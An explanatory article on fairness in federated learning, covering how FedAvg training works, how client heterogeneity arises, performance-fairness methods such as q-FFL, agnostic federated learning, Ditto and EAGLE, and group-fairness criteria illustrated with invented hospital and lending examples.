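# Fairness definitions in federated learning: group, performance, collaborative and participation fairness compared

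## How federated learning works and where unfairness can arise

Federated learning trains one machine learning model, or a set of related models, on data that many parties hold and do not share. The parties may be phones, hospitals or banks. Each party trains on its own records and sends a server only the resulting changes to the model. The server merges the changes and returns the improved model. The parties differ in how much data they have, what equipment they run and whom they serve, so the finished model can suit some of them better than others. The rules for joining and for sharing the benefits can also favour some parties. Researchers studying these problems use the word "fairness" in four different senses.

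McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google coined the term "federated learning" in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016) for training done by "a loose federation of participating devices" coordinated by a central server. They called the devices clients, a name that now covers any party that holds data and trains locally. They focused on the photographs and typed text on people's phones, which are useful for training but private. By 2019 Google was using the technique in its Gboard keyboard and Apple in its QuickType keyboard, according to *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019). Institutions have since begun using it too. Swift, which runs a messaging network for banks, tried it for fraud detection with 13 banks on ten million synthetic transactions, according to Payment Expert's *Swift pilots AI fraud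 shield as banks look for united defence* (2025).

The definition of federated learning has loosened a little. In Avent and colleagues' definition, the raw data stay with the client, and only narrow updates meant for immediate merging leave it. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) proposes defining the method by its privacy principles instead. Google's newest system, which its engineers describe in *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (2026), relies on secure areas of processor hardware, whereas earlier systems required each phone to compute its own update. The account below follows the older arrangement because the literature on fairness developed around it.

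### One round of training

An engineer first turns a problem into a training task and picks a starting model. Training then proceeds in rounds.

At the start of each round, the server selects clients from those that meet its conditions. A phone might qualify only while it is idle, plugged in and on unmetered wi-fi, so that its owner doesn't notice the training. According to Avent and colleagues, a population of phones typically numbers between one million and ten billion, of which 50 to 5,000 take part in any one round.

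The selected clients download the current model and train it locally. Each client repeatedly takes a small batch of its own examples and adjusts the model slightly to reduce the error on them. It then sends its version back to the server. The server averages the versions it receives, often leaving out those that arrive late, and the average becomes the starting model for the next round. A model for phones may need 500 to 10,000 rounds, over one to ten days.

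After training, engineers test the model on standard datasets, or send it to clients that took no part in training to test on their own data. If it does well, they deploy it in stages. Some federations also reward clients at the end, with money or a better version of the model.

The quantity that training tries to make small is an average over clients:

$$\min_{w} F(w), \qquad F(w) = \sum_{k=1}^{m} p_k F_k(w)$$

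Here $w$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. There are $m$ clients, and $k$ picks out one of them. $F_k(w)$ is the average loss of the model on client $k$'s data:

$$F_k(w) = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i=1}^{n_k} \ell(w; x_i, y_i)$$

Client $k$ has $n_k$ examples, each with an input $x_i$ and a correct answer $y_i$. The loss $\ell$ is a penalty that grows as the model's prediction gets worse. The weight $p_k$ sets how much client $k$ counts. Weights cannot be negative and must add up to one. *Federated Learning* (Li, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2019) names two natural choices. The first is $p_k = n_k/n$, where $n$ is the number of examples across all clients. This counts every example equally, as if all the data were in one place. The second is $p_k = 1/m$, where $m$ is the number of clients, which counts every client equally.

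McMahan and colleagues' method for reaching this goal, federated averaging or FedAvg, is the standard one. If $S_t$ is the set of clients in round $t$ and $w_{t+1}^k$ is the version that client $k$ sends back, the server computes

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{\sum_{j \in S_t} n_j}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

so that a client with twice the data has twice the pull. When every client takes part and makes exactly one step, using all its data, this average equals one ordinary training step on the pooled data. FedAvg lets clients make many steps between averages, because sending models over a phone connection is slow and computing on the phone is cheap by comparison. The exact equivalence then goes. Averaging still tends to work because all clients start the round from the same model. McMahan and colleagues averaged two digit-recognition models that had started from different random parameters and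 got a bad one; when the two shared a starting point, the average beat both. There is no guarantee, though, and Li and colleagues warn that FedAvg can fail to settle at all when clients' data differ.

### Federations of institutions and federations of devices

A cross-silo federation consists of a few institutions, and a cross-device federation consists of very many phones or other devices. The figures below come from Avent and colleagues.

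| | Cross-silo | Cross-device |
|---|---|---|
| Typical clients | Hospitals, banks, regional data centres | Phones, connected sensors |
| Number of clients | 2 to 100 | Up to ten billion |
| Availability | Almost always | A fraction at any time, often varying with the hour |
| Participation | Possible in every round | Probably once per training task |
| Can the server address a particular client? | Yes | No |

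*A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) adds that devices face tighter limits on computing and communication than institutions do, and that each may hold less data. A real cross-silo federation can be quite small. In *Real world federated learning with a knowledge distilled transformer*, a study of heart scans, eight German university hospitals trained each model through a server at Heidelberg for 20 rounds, with ten passes over the local data per round.

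The last two rows of the table matter for fairness because some fairness rules require the server to recognise a client from one round to the next. It must do so to guarantee each client a share of the rounds or to reward each according to its record. The server can identify hospitals and banks by name, but phones in a typical cross-device system are anonymous to it, and most will never return during the same task.

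The objective above fits "horizontal" federated learning, the more common case, in which clients hold the same kinds of information about different people. Cross-silo clients may instead hold different information about the same people, as a bank and a shop in the same town might. Training on such data is called "vertical" federated learning and requires different methods.

### How clients differ

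Researchers in federated learning call differences between clients heterogeneity. In *Unraveling the Interconnected Axes of Heterogeneity in Machine Learning*, Molamohammadi, Le Roux and colleagues (2023) sort these differences into three categories: data, resources, and a category that covers values, culture and regulation.

Data can differ between clients in several ways, and Avent and colleagues give examples of each. The inputs may vary while the right answer for each input stays the same, as when people write the same word in different handwriting. The mix of answers may vary by location, as with kangaroos, which are found in Australia and in zoos. The same answer may go with different inputs, as when parked cars are covered in snow in some regions but never in others. The same input may call for different answers, since two people may finish the same half-typed sentence differently.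 Clients also hold very different amounts of data. If only the inputs vary, one model can in principle serve every client, but if the same input needs different answers on different clients, no single model can be right for all of them, and each may need its own.

Clients differ in processors, networks and battery power, and institutions also differ in money and expertise. These differences affect which clients take part in training. *Fairness in Federated Learning* (Mukhtiar, Mahmood and Sheng, 2025) describes systems that deliberately favour strong clients by setting minimum requirements for bandwidth or transmission speed. Other systems favour them by accident. A server that drops late responses will lose more phones in remote areas with poor connections, Li and colleagues point out, and the model will be biased towards well-connected places. Fast phones tend to be new, which ties speed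 to wealth. Phones with little data also finish early, so a preference for quick responses can favour light users of an app, even while weighting by dataset size favours heavy users. Which effect is stronger would have to be measured in each system.

Time of day also affects which phones are picked. Phones mostly qualify at night, when they are charging. People on night shifts connect at other hours, when fewer phones are available, so a server that draws from whichever phones are available may pick theirs more often. McMahan and colleagues noted in 2016 that speakers of American and British English are likely to plug in their phones at different times.

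The third kind of difference is in clients' circumstances. *Fairness in Federated Learning* (Taik, Chehbouni and Farnadi, 2025) calls this contextual heterogeneity, meaning differences in the legal, institutional and social conditions that shape what a client may collect or share. These conditions can affect the other two kinds of difference. For example, a clinic with little money may have digitised few of its records, so it brings a small dataset to the federation and has little influence if clients are weighted by dataset size.

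### A good average with one badly served client

Suppose that three hospitals, invented for the purpose, train a diagnostic model together, and that training could arrive at either of two models.

| | Weight by size | Accuracy of model 1 | Accuracy of model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A, 6,000 patients | 0.60 | 92% | 91% |
| Hospital B, 3,900 patients | 0.39 | 90% | 89% |
| Hospital C, 100 patients | 0.01 | 60% | 85% |
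| Average weighted by size | | 90.9% | 90.2% |
| Average with equal weights | | 80.7% | 88.3% |

To keep the arithmetic simple, let the loss be the share of wrong diagnoses. With weights by size, model 1 has

$$F = 0.60 \times 0.08 + 0.39 \times 0.10 + 0.01 \times 0.40 = 0.091$$

and model 2 has $F = 0.098$. The objective therefore favours model 1, which diagnoses 99 more patients correctly at the two large hospitals and 25 fewer at the small one. Nobody who sees only the figure of 90.9% will know that hospital C gets two diagnoses in five wrong.

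Sizes like these occur in practice. *Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction* (Wichmann, Bigoto and Chiavegatto Filho, 2025) used data from 17,022 patients in 21 Brazilian hospitals, the smallest of which had 86 patients. Weighting by size would give that hospital about 0.5% of the total weight. If the model went from being right about all of its patients to being wrong about all of them, the overall error rate would rise by only about half a percentage point.

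Weighting clients equally would reverse the choice between the two models, but equal weights are not neutral either. If nine in ten clients are city hospitals, equal weights favour whatever suits city hospitals. Hospital C may still benefit from joining even if its results are worse than the other clients', because a model trained on its 100 patients alone might perform even worse. In the Brazilian federation, the hospitals that gained substantially over training alone were mainly those with fewer than 500 patients.

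### The server, the clients and the people affected

Three parties have a stake in federated learning: the organisation that runs the server, the clients, and the people the model makes decisions or predictions about. The organisation wants an accurate model soon and at low cost. Clients want a model that works on their own data, and perhaps some return for the data and computing they put in.

When the client is a phone, it usually corresponds to one person, who both supplies the data and is affected by the model. A phone keyboard, for example, learns from its owner's typing and suggests words to that owner, who bears the result if the model works badly. But several people may share one device, which Avent and colleagues note is common outside Western countries, and people who own no suitable device contribute nothing to a model that may later affect them.

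When a hospital or bank joins a federation, the institution is the client that trains and receives the model, but the model also affects its patients or customers. A patient gets a diagnosis, and a bank's customer may have a payment blocked by a fraud model without having heard of the federation that trained it. The model can work well for an institution on average but poorly for some of the people who depend on it. The server often cannot detect this because, as Taik and colleagues observe, it typically lacks any breakdown of clients' data by race, sex or other personal characteristics.

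### Four meanings of fairness and their place in the round

In *Towards Fairness-Aware Federated Learning*, Shi, Yu and Leung (2021) link each notion of fairness to a stage of training and to the party whose interest it serves. The discussion below follows the order of a training round.

Participation fairness applies at selection: every client should have an adequate chance of being chosen for training.

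Performance fairness requires a model to work about equally well for all clients, or as well as possible for the worst-served one. It applies to local training and aggregation, and evaluating the model across clients shows whether it has been achieved. Li, Sanjabi and colleagues (2019) gave the equal-performance version its usual definition in *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning*, where one model is fairer than another if its performance is more uniform across clients.

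Group fairness also applies to local training and aggregation, but evaluating it requires comparing people instead of clients. The model's decisions or errors should not differ between groups defined by a sensitive attribute such as sex or race. Shi and colleagues describe group fairness as protecting the model's eventual users, whereas participation and performance fairness primarily serve the clients.

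Collaborative fairness concerns the last step, the reward. Clients that contribute more should receive more money or a better model. To set rewards this way, the server must first estimate what each client contributed during training. Some systems also use these estimates to choose clients for later rounds.

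## Performance fairness: every client should get a model that works about equally well

In the example above, Hospital C got two in five diagnoses wrong even though the federation's average accuracy was above 90%. Supporters of performance fairness object to this outcome because they regard the shared model as a service to the clients, and they think a service should not fail some users to raise the average. Li and colleagues compare the model to a wireless network in their paper on fair resource allocation. An operator that maximises total traffic may leave some users with a very poor connection, and network engineers have long used rules that prevent this. Minimising the average loss has the same weakness, because it guarantees nothing to any single client.

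Performance fairness also matters in practice, because clients who expect a bad model have little reason to join (Kharaghani, Dadras and Löfstedt, 2025, *FAIRVAR*). A model trained for average performance may, moreover, fit the wrong population. In *Agnostic Federated Learning*, Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019) ask why anyone should want a model fitted to whichever clients happened to supply the training data. They imagine a server that mostly reaches expensive phones, where 70% of owners are technical users, compared with 5% for the cheaper phones that most people carry. A model trained on the average will suit owners of the expensive phones but may work badly for the majority who end up using it.

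### Low variance, the worst-off client, or equal gain

Researchers have turned this aim into mathematics in three main ways.

The most common version asks for low variance across clients. If $a_k(w)$ is the accuracy of model $w$ on client $k$'s test data and $\bar a(w)$ is the mean over the $m$ clients, then $w$ is fairer than another model when it has the smaller

$$\mathrm{Var}(w) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\bigl(a_k(w)-\bar a(w)\bigr)^2$$

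In the three-hospital example, model 1's accuracies of 92%, 90% and 60% have a variance of 214, while model 2's accuracies of 91%, 89% and 85% have a variance of 6. A model that was right 60% of the time at every hospital would have a variance of zero, so by this measure it would count as the fairest. Li and colleagues therefore add informally that the average should stay about the same. Kharaghani and colleagues make this condition part of the definition by comparing variances only among models whose average loss is within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the best possible average.

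A second version looks only at the worst-served client and minimises its loss:

$$\min_w \max_k F_k(w)$$

In this version of performance fairness, only the performance of the worst-off client matters, whichever client that is. *Achieving Distributive Justice in Federated Learning via Uncertainty Quantification* (Carey and Wu, 2025) matches this version with the philosopher John Rawls's difference principle, and equal performance with egalitarianism.

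The third version measures each client against what it could have achieved with its own data. Let $F_k^*$ be the lowest loss that any model of the chosen type can reach on client $k$'s data. The client's loss gap is

$$r_k(w) = F_k(w) - F_k^*$$

and a fair model makes these gaps similar. Chu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *FOCUS*, proposed an early form of this, in which unfairness is the largest difference in gap between any two clients. They were worried about federations where some clients have clean data and others have noisy data. Equal accuracy would then drag the first kind of client down towards the second, and clients with good data might leave.

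### Agnostic federated learning

Mohri and colleagues' method pursues the second version. They assume that the people who will use the model are some mixture of the clients, in proportions nobody knows, and they look for the model that does best under the least favourable mixture:

$$\min_w \max_{\lambda \in \Lambda} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \lambda_k F_k(w)$$

The mixture weights $\lambda_k$ are non-negative and add up to one, and $\Lambda$ is the set of mixtures under consideration. If $\Lambda$ contains every possible mixture, the maximum is reached by putting all the weight on the client with the largest loss, since a weighted average cannot exceed its largest member. The problem then reduces to minimising the largest client loss.

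Mohri and colleagues describe training as a game between two players. One adjusts the model to reduce the loss, and the other adjusts the clients' weights in the mixture to increase it. Each step moves the model a little way down the gradient of the current mixture's loss, raises each client's weight in proportion to its loss, and then corrects the weights so they sum to one. Clients with high losses gain influence until the model improves for them.

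An example from their proof, adapted here to two phone keyboards, shows the effect. After the same few words, the owner of phone 1 always types "tomorrow", and the owner of phone 2 types "tomorrow" half the time and "today" the other half. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the typed word. Minimizing the average loss across the two phones produces a model that gives "tomorrow" a probability of 0.75, with a loss of 0.29 for phone 1 and 0.84 for phone 2. The agnostic method lowers the probability to 0.5, and both phones then have a loss of 0.69. Phone 2's loss falls by 0.14, while phone 1's rises by 0.41. More data would not change this, because the example already assumes exact knowledge of both owners' habits.

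Mohri and colleagues call the resulting notion good-intent fairness. They first define it for protected classes, such as men and women, by treating each class as one of the populations in the mixture. Training then cannot fit one class at the expense of the worst-served one. They say explicitly that this does not address bias in the data. If women's salaries in a training set are lower because employers discriminated, a model that predicts those salaries accurately for everybody will satisfy good-intent fairness.

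The method also works poorly with large numbers of clients. Its guarantee for new data depends on the client with the fewest examples, and a phone may have only a few hundred. Ro, Chen and colleagues (*Communication-Efficient Agnostic Federated Averaging*, 2021) therefore apply the maximum to a few large "domains", such as regions or types of text, instead of to single clients. They tested the method on posts from the programming forum Stack Overflow and, in a live experiment at Google, on Spanish keyboards used on millions of devices. The table gives perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better.

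| | FedAvg | Agnostic version |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow, answers (harder) | 53.1 | 51.9 |
| Stack Overflow, questions | 43.4 | 52.7 |
| Spanish, Argentina (hardest) | 56.0 | 53.4 |
| Spanish, Latin America | 50.5 | 60.6 |
| Spanish, United States | 44.2 | 52.2 |

Ro and colleagues report this as a success because the hardest domain improved in both tests, but the losses elsewhere were large. Answers gained 1.2 points, while questions lost 9.3. In the keyboard test, the highest of the three perplexities rose from 56.0 to 60.6, so the worst-served domain after the change was worse off than the worst-served domain before it. The agnostic model scored close to one trained on Argentine data alone, which had perplexities of 55.0, 62.2 and 52.8 on the three Spanish domains.

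### q-FFL: from the average to the worst case

Li and colleagues wanted something less rigid. Their objective, q-fair federated learning or q-FFL, borrows a formula from the allocation of bandwidth in wireless networks:

$$\min_w \; \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{p_k}{q+1}\, F_k(w)^{q+1}$$

Raising a loss to a power makes large losses count for more. Differentiating one term shows by how much. The exponent $q+1$ comes down and cancels the denominator, which leaves

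$$p_k\, F_k(w)^{q}\, \nabla F_k(w)$$

This is the client's ordinary gradient, multiplied by its usual weight $p_k$ and by its current loss to the power $q$. Suppose two clients have equal $p_k$ and losses of 1 and 2. At $q=0$ their gradients are weighted 1 to 1, as in the standard objective. At $q=1$ they are weighted 1 to 2, and at $q=5$, 1 to 32. As $q$ grows, the client with the largest loss dominates, and the objective approaches the agnostic one. The weights also change during training, so once the second client's loss falls to 1, the two count equally. Li and colleagues think this explains why q-FFL gave more even test results than fixed equal weights, which can overfit to clients with very little data.

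Raising a client's loss to a power complicates local training, because FedAvg's local steps rely on the loss being an average over the client's examples, and a power of an average is generally not such an average. In Li and colleagues' algorithm, q-FedAvg, each client trains as usual and then multiplies its update by $F_k^q$ before sending it. The server divides the sum of these updates by an estimate of how sharply the new objective curves, so engineers can try several values of $q$ without finding a new step size for each.

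Li and colleagues tested q-FFL on four datasets: synthetic data, vehicle sensor readings, tweets to classify by sentiment, and lines from Shakespeare's plays, where the model predicts the next character of text. They chose a value of $q$ for each dataset and averaged the results over five random splits. Each cell in the table shows the result at $q=0$ followed by the result at the chosen value.

| Dataset | Chosen $q$ | Average accuracy (%) | Worst tenth of clients (%) | Best tenth of clients (%) | Variance |
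|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 1 | 80.8 → 79.0 | 18.8 → 31.1 | 100 → 100 | 724 → 472 |
| Vehicle | 5 | 87.3 → 87.7 | 43.0 → 69.9 | 95.7 → 94.0 | 291 → 48 |
| Tweets | 1 | 65.1 → 66.5 | 15.9 → 23.0 | 100 → 100 | 697 → 509 |
| Shakespeare | 0.001 | 51.1 → 52.1 | 39.7 → 42.1 | 72.9 → 69.0 | 82 → 54 |

The main result, published in 2020, was that variance fell by an average of 45% with about the same average accuracy. Much of that comes from the vehicle data, where variance fell by 84%, compared with 27% to 35% on the other three datasets. The Shakespeare figure looks doubtful because, at $q=0.001$, a client with twice the loss of another gets less than 0.1% more weight, and the variances differed so much between runs (82 ± 41 against 54 ± 27) that chance could explain the drop.

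On two small datasets that Mohri and colleagues had used, q-FFL achieved higher worst-case accuracy than the agnostic method, even though the agnostic method is designed to optimise the worst case. In the clothing-recognition task, accuracy on shirts, the hardest class, was 66.0% with the standard objective, 71.4% with the agnostic method and 74.7% with q-FFL at a high $q$. Accuracy on T-shirts fell from 85.9% to 78.7% under q-FFL.

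Later comparisons have been less favorable to q-FFL. Kharaghani and colleagues tested several methods on image datasets divided among 50 or 100 clients, all of which took part in every round. On Tiny ImageNet, q-FFL had slightly higher variance than FedAvg at all three levels of heterogeneity. On CIFAR-100, its variance was lower at one level and about equal at the other two. *FedPCD* (Irshaid, Varam and AlHajri, 2026) used 100 clients, with 5% or 10% taking part in each round. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, q-FFL gave a lower spread than FedAvg in all six settings, but usually by less than one percentage point. Its best result on that dataset came with the most heterogeneous data and the fewest participants, where accuracy for the worst tenth of clients rose from 18.7% to 24.0%. The 2020 result therefore seems to depend a good deal on the data, and 45% is a poor guide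 to what new users should expect.

Weighting clients by loss may also overlook the cause of a client's high loss. In *FairGFL*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied federations whose clients hold parts of one network of people or transactions, such as banks with customers in common. Performance becomes uneven when some clients' data overlap with others' much more than average. Methods such as q-FFL give more weight to clients with high losses but ignore this overlap. Zhou and colleagues got more even results by estimating the overlap privately and basing the weights on it.

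### A separate model for each client

Reweighting cannot help clients that need different answers to the same input. Li, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Ditto*, instead give each client $k$ a model of its own, $v_k$, and tie it to the shared model $w^*$:

$$\min_{v_k} \; F_k(v_k) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert v_k - w^* \rVert^2$$

The second term penalises distance from the shared model, and $\lambda$ (unrelated to the mixture weights above) sets the strength of the penalty. At $\lambda = 0$ each client trains alone, and as $\lambda$ grows each client's model approaches the shared one. A client with plenty of unusual data does best with a small $\lambda$, while a client with few examples needs a larger one to benefit from the other clients' data.

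Ditto also aims for even performance, which its paper measures by the standard deviation across devices. The paper compares Ditto with TERM, an improved version of q-FFL. Averaged over the datasets, Ditto had about 10% lower variance and 5 percentage points higher accuracy. On handwritten characters, the shared model reached 80.4% accuracy with a standard deviation of 11 points, models trained on each device alone reached 62.8% with 15, and Ditto reached 83.4% with 9.

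Ditto also avoids a risk of giving more weight to clients with high losses. A client's loss may be high because its data are corrupt, and the extra weight then increases the influence of the bad data. When 20% of devices in a clothing-recognition test had false labels, TERM's accuracy on the honest devices fell from 90.9% to 75.1%. The ordinary shared model's accuracy fell by only 1.4 points, and Ditto's did not fall. However, each device must store its personalised model between rounds, and a client that never takes part gets only the shared model.

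### Levelling down

All the methods so far try to reduce differences in loss between clients. The most serious objection is that these differences may come from the data, in which case a shared model can remove them only by getting worse for at least one client.

*Loss Gap Parity for Fairness in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Erraji, Perrot and Bellet, 2026) describes a limit of loss parity, which means equal losses across clients. No model can bring client $k$ below its best achievable loss $F_k^*$, so if all clients have the same loss, it must be at least as high as the largest $F_k^*$ in the federation. For example, if two clients have best achievable losses of 0.1 and 0.5, exact loss parity puts both at 0.5 or above, which is at least five times the first client's best. Equal gaps would allow losses of 0.2 and 0.6, with each client 0.1 above its own best.

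Strictly speaking, levelling down means that the better-off lose and the worse-off gain nothing. Moving from losses of 0.2 and 0.6 to 0.5 and 0.5 does not quite fit, because the second client's loss falls by 0.1 while the first's rises by 0.3. Someone who gives priority to the worst-off could defend that change. A model that gave both clients a loss of 0.6 would be indefensible, because it would harm the first client without helping the second. Yet both models satisfy loss parity equally well, so low variance alone is not enough to distinguish them.

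The strict kind does occur in experiments. Irshaid and colleagues found that the agnostic method had the lowest spread of any method in all six settings on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of image. But its average accuracy was between 5.6% and 14.6%, compared with 9.1% to 19.9% for plain FedAvg. The worst tenth of clients also did worse than under FedAvg every time, for example 7.4% against 12.7% in one of the easier settings. In Kharaghani and colleagues' tests on the same images, the agnostic method was less even than FedAvg when the data was most heterogeneous, with more than five times the variance. Mohri and colleagues had recommended grouping clients into larger domains when there are many of them, so the common practice of testing on 100 separate clients is unfavourable to the method.

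One reply is to keep the aim of even performance and rule out bad ways of reaching it. Kharaghani and colleagues' tolerance $\varepsilon$ does this in the definition. Irshaid and colleagues do it in the algorithm. Their server starts from the direction $g_0$ in which FedAvg would move the model and looks for the nearest direction $d$ that also makes some progress for each client:

$$\min_d \; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert d - g_0 \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad g_i \cdot d \ge \tau \;\text{ for every client } i$$

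Here $g_i$ is the direction that client $i$ would choose, scaled to length one, and $\tau$ is the minimum progress required. If FedAvg's direction already satisfies every client's condition, the server uses it unchanged. This method, FedPCD, had the highest average accuracy in all 18 settings tested and the best result for the worst-performing tenth of clients in 17. With the most heterogeneous CIFAR-10 data and 5% participation, FedPCD raised average accuracy from FedAvg's 48.1% to 71.9%, and accuracy for the worst tenth from 18.7% to 52.9%.

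Gains of that size for both the average and the worst-off clients suggest that some of the unfairness in these benchmarks comes from poor training under heterogeneity, and that better training can remove it without making the model worse for any client. However, the benchmarks are ordinary image datasets that researchers have split artificially, and the FedPCD figures are the best results from six values of $\tau$. The server also keeps each client's most recent update for ten rounds, so it has to recognise clients, which a typical cross-device system cannot do.

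### Loss gap parity and EAGLE

Erraji and colleagues address levelling down by equalizing the gaps $r_k$ instead of the losses. A model satisfies their criterion, loss gap parity, when the variance of these gaps is at most some small $\varepsilon$. This is the same as loss parity if every client has the same best achievable loss, but the two criteria differ when some clients' data are harder to predict than others'.

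Their algorithm, EAGLE, adds the variance of the gaps, multiplied by a number $\lambda$, to the average loss. In practice, this means giving each of the $K$ clients a new weight after every round:

$$\omega_k = 1 + \frac{4\lambda}{K-1}\sum_{k' \ne k}\bigl(r_k - r_{k'}\bigr)$$

A client whose gap is larger than the others' gets a weight above one. Before the federation starts, each client trains the best model it can on part of its own data and uses the loss on the rest to estimate $F_k^*$. In each round, it computes its gap on the model it receives, multiplies its training steps by its current weight, and returns the updated model and the gap. The server averages the models equally and computes the weights for the next round.

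EAGLE and q-FFL can favour different clients. Suppose one client has a loss of 0.3 and a best loss of 0.1, while a second has a loss of 0.6 and a best loss of 0.5. At $q=1$, q-FFL gives the second client twice the weight of the first because its loss is twice as high. EAGLE compares the gaps between current and best loss, which are 0.2 and 0.1, so with $\lambda=1$ it gives the first client a weight of 1.4 and the second 0.6. If $\lambda$ goes above 2.5, the second client's weight becomes negative, and its contribution to training then makes the model worse on its data. Erraji and colleagues rescale the weights to keep training stable but preserve their signs, so EAGLE can also level down.

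In one experiment, five clients held 8,000 handwritten digits between them, and the share of ambiguous digits ranged from none at the first client to all at the last. A negative gap means the shared model performed better than the one the client had trained alone.

| Method | Largest gap | Smallest gap | Accuracy | Variance of gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | −0.083 | −0.877 | 88.9% | 0.081 |
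| Agnostic method | −0.016 | −0.822 | 88.2% | 0.083 |
| q-FFL, $q=1$ | −0.084 | −0.886 | 88.9% | 0.084 |
| EAGLE, $\lambda=0.3$ | −0.099 | −0.896 | 89.7% | 0.086 |
| EAGLE, $\lambda=1$ | −0.002 | −0.506 | 84.3% | 0.034 |
| EAGLE, $\lambda=3$ | 0.322 | 0.140 | 81.8% | 0.005 |

At $\lambda=0.3$, EAGLE raised accuracy and slightly helped the client with the largest gap, but the gaps were no more equal than under FedAvg. At $\lambda=3$, the gaps were almost equal, but every client would have done better by training alone.

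The results on EMNIST, a larger set of handwritten characters, were more favourable. With ten very different clients and $\lambda=1$, EAGLE reduced the variance of the gaps from FedAvg's 0.033 to 0.020 and the largest gap from 0.106 to 0.073, while accuracy dropped only from 69.2% to 68.7%. However, the largest gap varied between runs by 0.170 for FedAvg and 0.123 for EAGLE, so the improvement for the worst-off client is uncertain.

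EAGLE needs every client to be available throughout training, which suits a federation of hospitals better than one of phones. It also needs a good value of $\lambda$. The hardest requirement to meet is an estimate of each client's best loss. A client with little data cannot estimate this reliably, and the server cannot check the estimate. A client that reports too low a value appears to have a larger gap and gets more weight.

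Even with an accurate estimate, EAGLE can have the odd effect of reducing a small hospital's weight. The hospital's own model is likely to be poor, so the shared model will beat it easily, and the hospital's gap will be strongly negative. EAGLE then shifts weight to clients that have gained less. This rule would tend to reduce the weights of hospitals like the small ones that gained from joining the Brazilian COVID-19 federation.

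The criteria can give very different results for the two phones in Mohri and colleagues' example. The best achievable loss is 0 for phone 1 and 0.69 for phone 2, whose owner is unpredictable. Equalizing the gaps between actual and best achievable loss requires the model to give "tomorrow" a probability of 0.8, with losses of 0.22 and 0.92. Phone 2 is then worse off than under plain averaging, which may be acceptable if its owner's typing really is random. But Carey and Wu describe a hospital whose scans are poor because it has less money for equipment, in a network that wants patients to get the same quality of care everywhere. The hospital's best achievable loss is also high, so loss gap parity would count a worse model for its patients as fair.

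## Group fairness: the model should not treat demographic groups differently

Supporters of group fairness argue that people subject to decisions, such as patients, borrowers and job applicants, have a claim to equal treatment whichever institution holds their records. Performance fairness compares clients, so it will not reveal that a hospital's model misses more illness in women than in men, which can happen even when the model's average accuracy is good. *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (Salazar, Araujo and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a job recommender that systematically favours men. It adds that one client may hold data on several groups, so comparing clients cannot replace comparing groups.

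Federated learning may also help achieve group fairness. In *Minimax Demographic Group Fairness in Federated Learning*, Papadaki, Martinez and colleagues (2022) describe hospitals that each serve mainly one demographic group because of their location. Such a hospital has too few records from other groups to train a model that works for them, and privacy law may stop it from obtaining records from elsewhere. Training together lets each hospital learn from patients it rarely treats.

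### Three criteria

Let $D=1$ stand for a favourable decision, such as approving a loan, and $T=1$ for the outcome that would justify it, such as repayment. $A$ is the person's group, X or Y.

Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, requires equal rates of favourable decisions:

$$\Pr(D=1 \mid A=\mathrm{X}) = \Pr(D=1 \mid A=\mathrm{Y})$$

Equal opportunity requires equal rates only among people who merit the favourable decision:

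$$\Pr(D=1 \mid T=1, A=\mathrm{X}) = \Pr(D=1 \mid T=1, A=\mathrm{Y})$$

Equalised odds adds the same requirement for people who do not merit it:

$$\Pr(D=1 \mid T=t, A=\mathrm{X}) = \Pr(D=1 \mid T=t, A=\mathrm{Y}) \quad \text{for } t=0 \text{ and } t=1$$

The fairness gap is the difference between the two sides. For equalised odds it is the larger of the two differences. Here is an invented lender with 100 applicants from each group:

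| | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 48 | 24 |
| Would repay, refused | 12 | 6 |
| Would default, approved | 12 | 7 |
| Would default, refused | 28 | 63 |

The lender satisfies equal opportunity, since in each group it approves 80% of the applicants who would repay. It fails equalised odds by 20 percentage points, because it approves 30% of those who would default in group X and 10% in group Y. It fails demographic parity by 29 points, because it approves 60% of all applicants in group X and 31% in group Y.

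A better model would not remove the last gap. A lender that approved exactly the people who would repay would approve 60% of group X and 30% of group Y. More generally, if a share $p$ of a group would repay, its approval rate is

$$p \times (\text{rate among repayers}) + (1-p) \times (\text{rate among defaulters})$$

Under equalised odds, the two rates in this expression are the same for both groups. If $p$ differs between the groups, their approval rates can then match only if the lender approves defaulters as readily as repayers, which makes the model useless. The lender must therefore choose between equalised odds and demographic parity when the groups' outcomes differ, and the choice depends largely on whether the recorded outcomes are trustworthy. If they reflect past discrimination, as in Mohri and colleagues' example of women's salaries, equal error rates can preserve it. But demographic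 parity can mean lending to people who will default if the recorded outcomes are sound.

### Fair at each bank, unfair overall

In a federation, each criterion applies at two levels. Ezzeldin, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *FairFed*, call a model globally fair if it is fair on all clients' data pooled, and locally fair at a client if it is fair on that client's data. If every client has the same kind of population, the two coincide. Otherwise they can differ greatly, as with these two banks:

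| | Group X approved | Group Y approved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank 1 | 72 of 90 (80%) | 8 of 10 (80%) | 0 |
| Bank 2 | 4 of 10 (40%) | 36 of 90 (40%) | 0 |
| Both banks | 76 of 100 (76%) | 44 of 100 (44%) | 32 points |

Each bank treats its own applicants alike, but most of group X applies to the generous bank and most of group Y to the strict one. If the banks approve shares $r_1$ and $r_2$ of their applicants, the pooled gap is

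$$(0.9r_1+0.1r_2)-(0.1r_1+0.9r_2)=0.8\,(r_1-r_2)$$

As long as each bank treats the groups equally, the pooled gap can close only if both banks approve the same share of applicants.

A model can also have equal approval rates across the pooled data while discriminating at every client. Suppose two clients are the same size and each has as many men as women. If the model approves every man and no women at one client, and every woman and no men at the other, the pooled approval rate is 50% for both groups.

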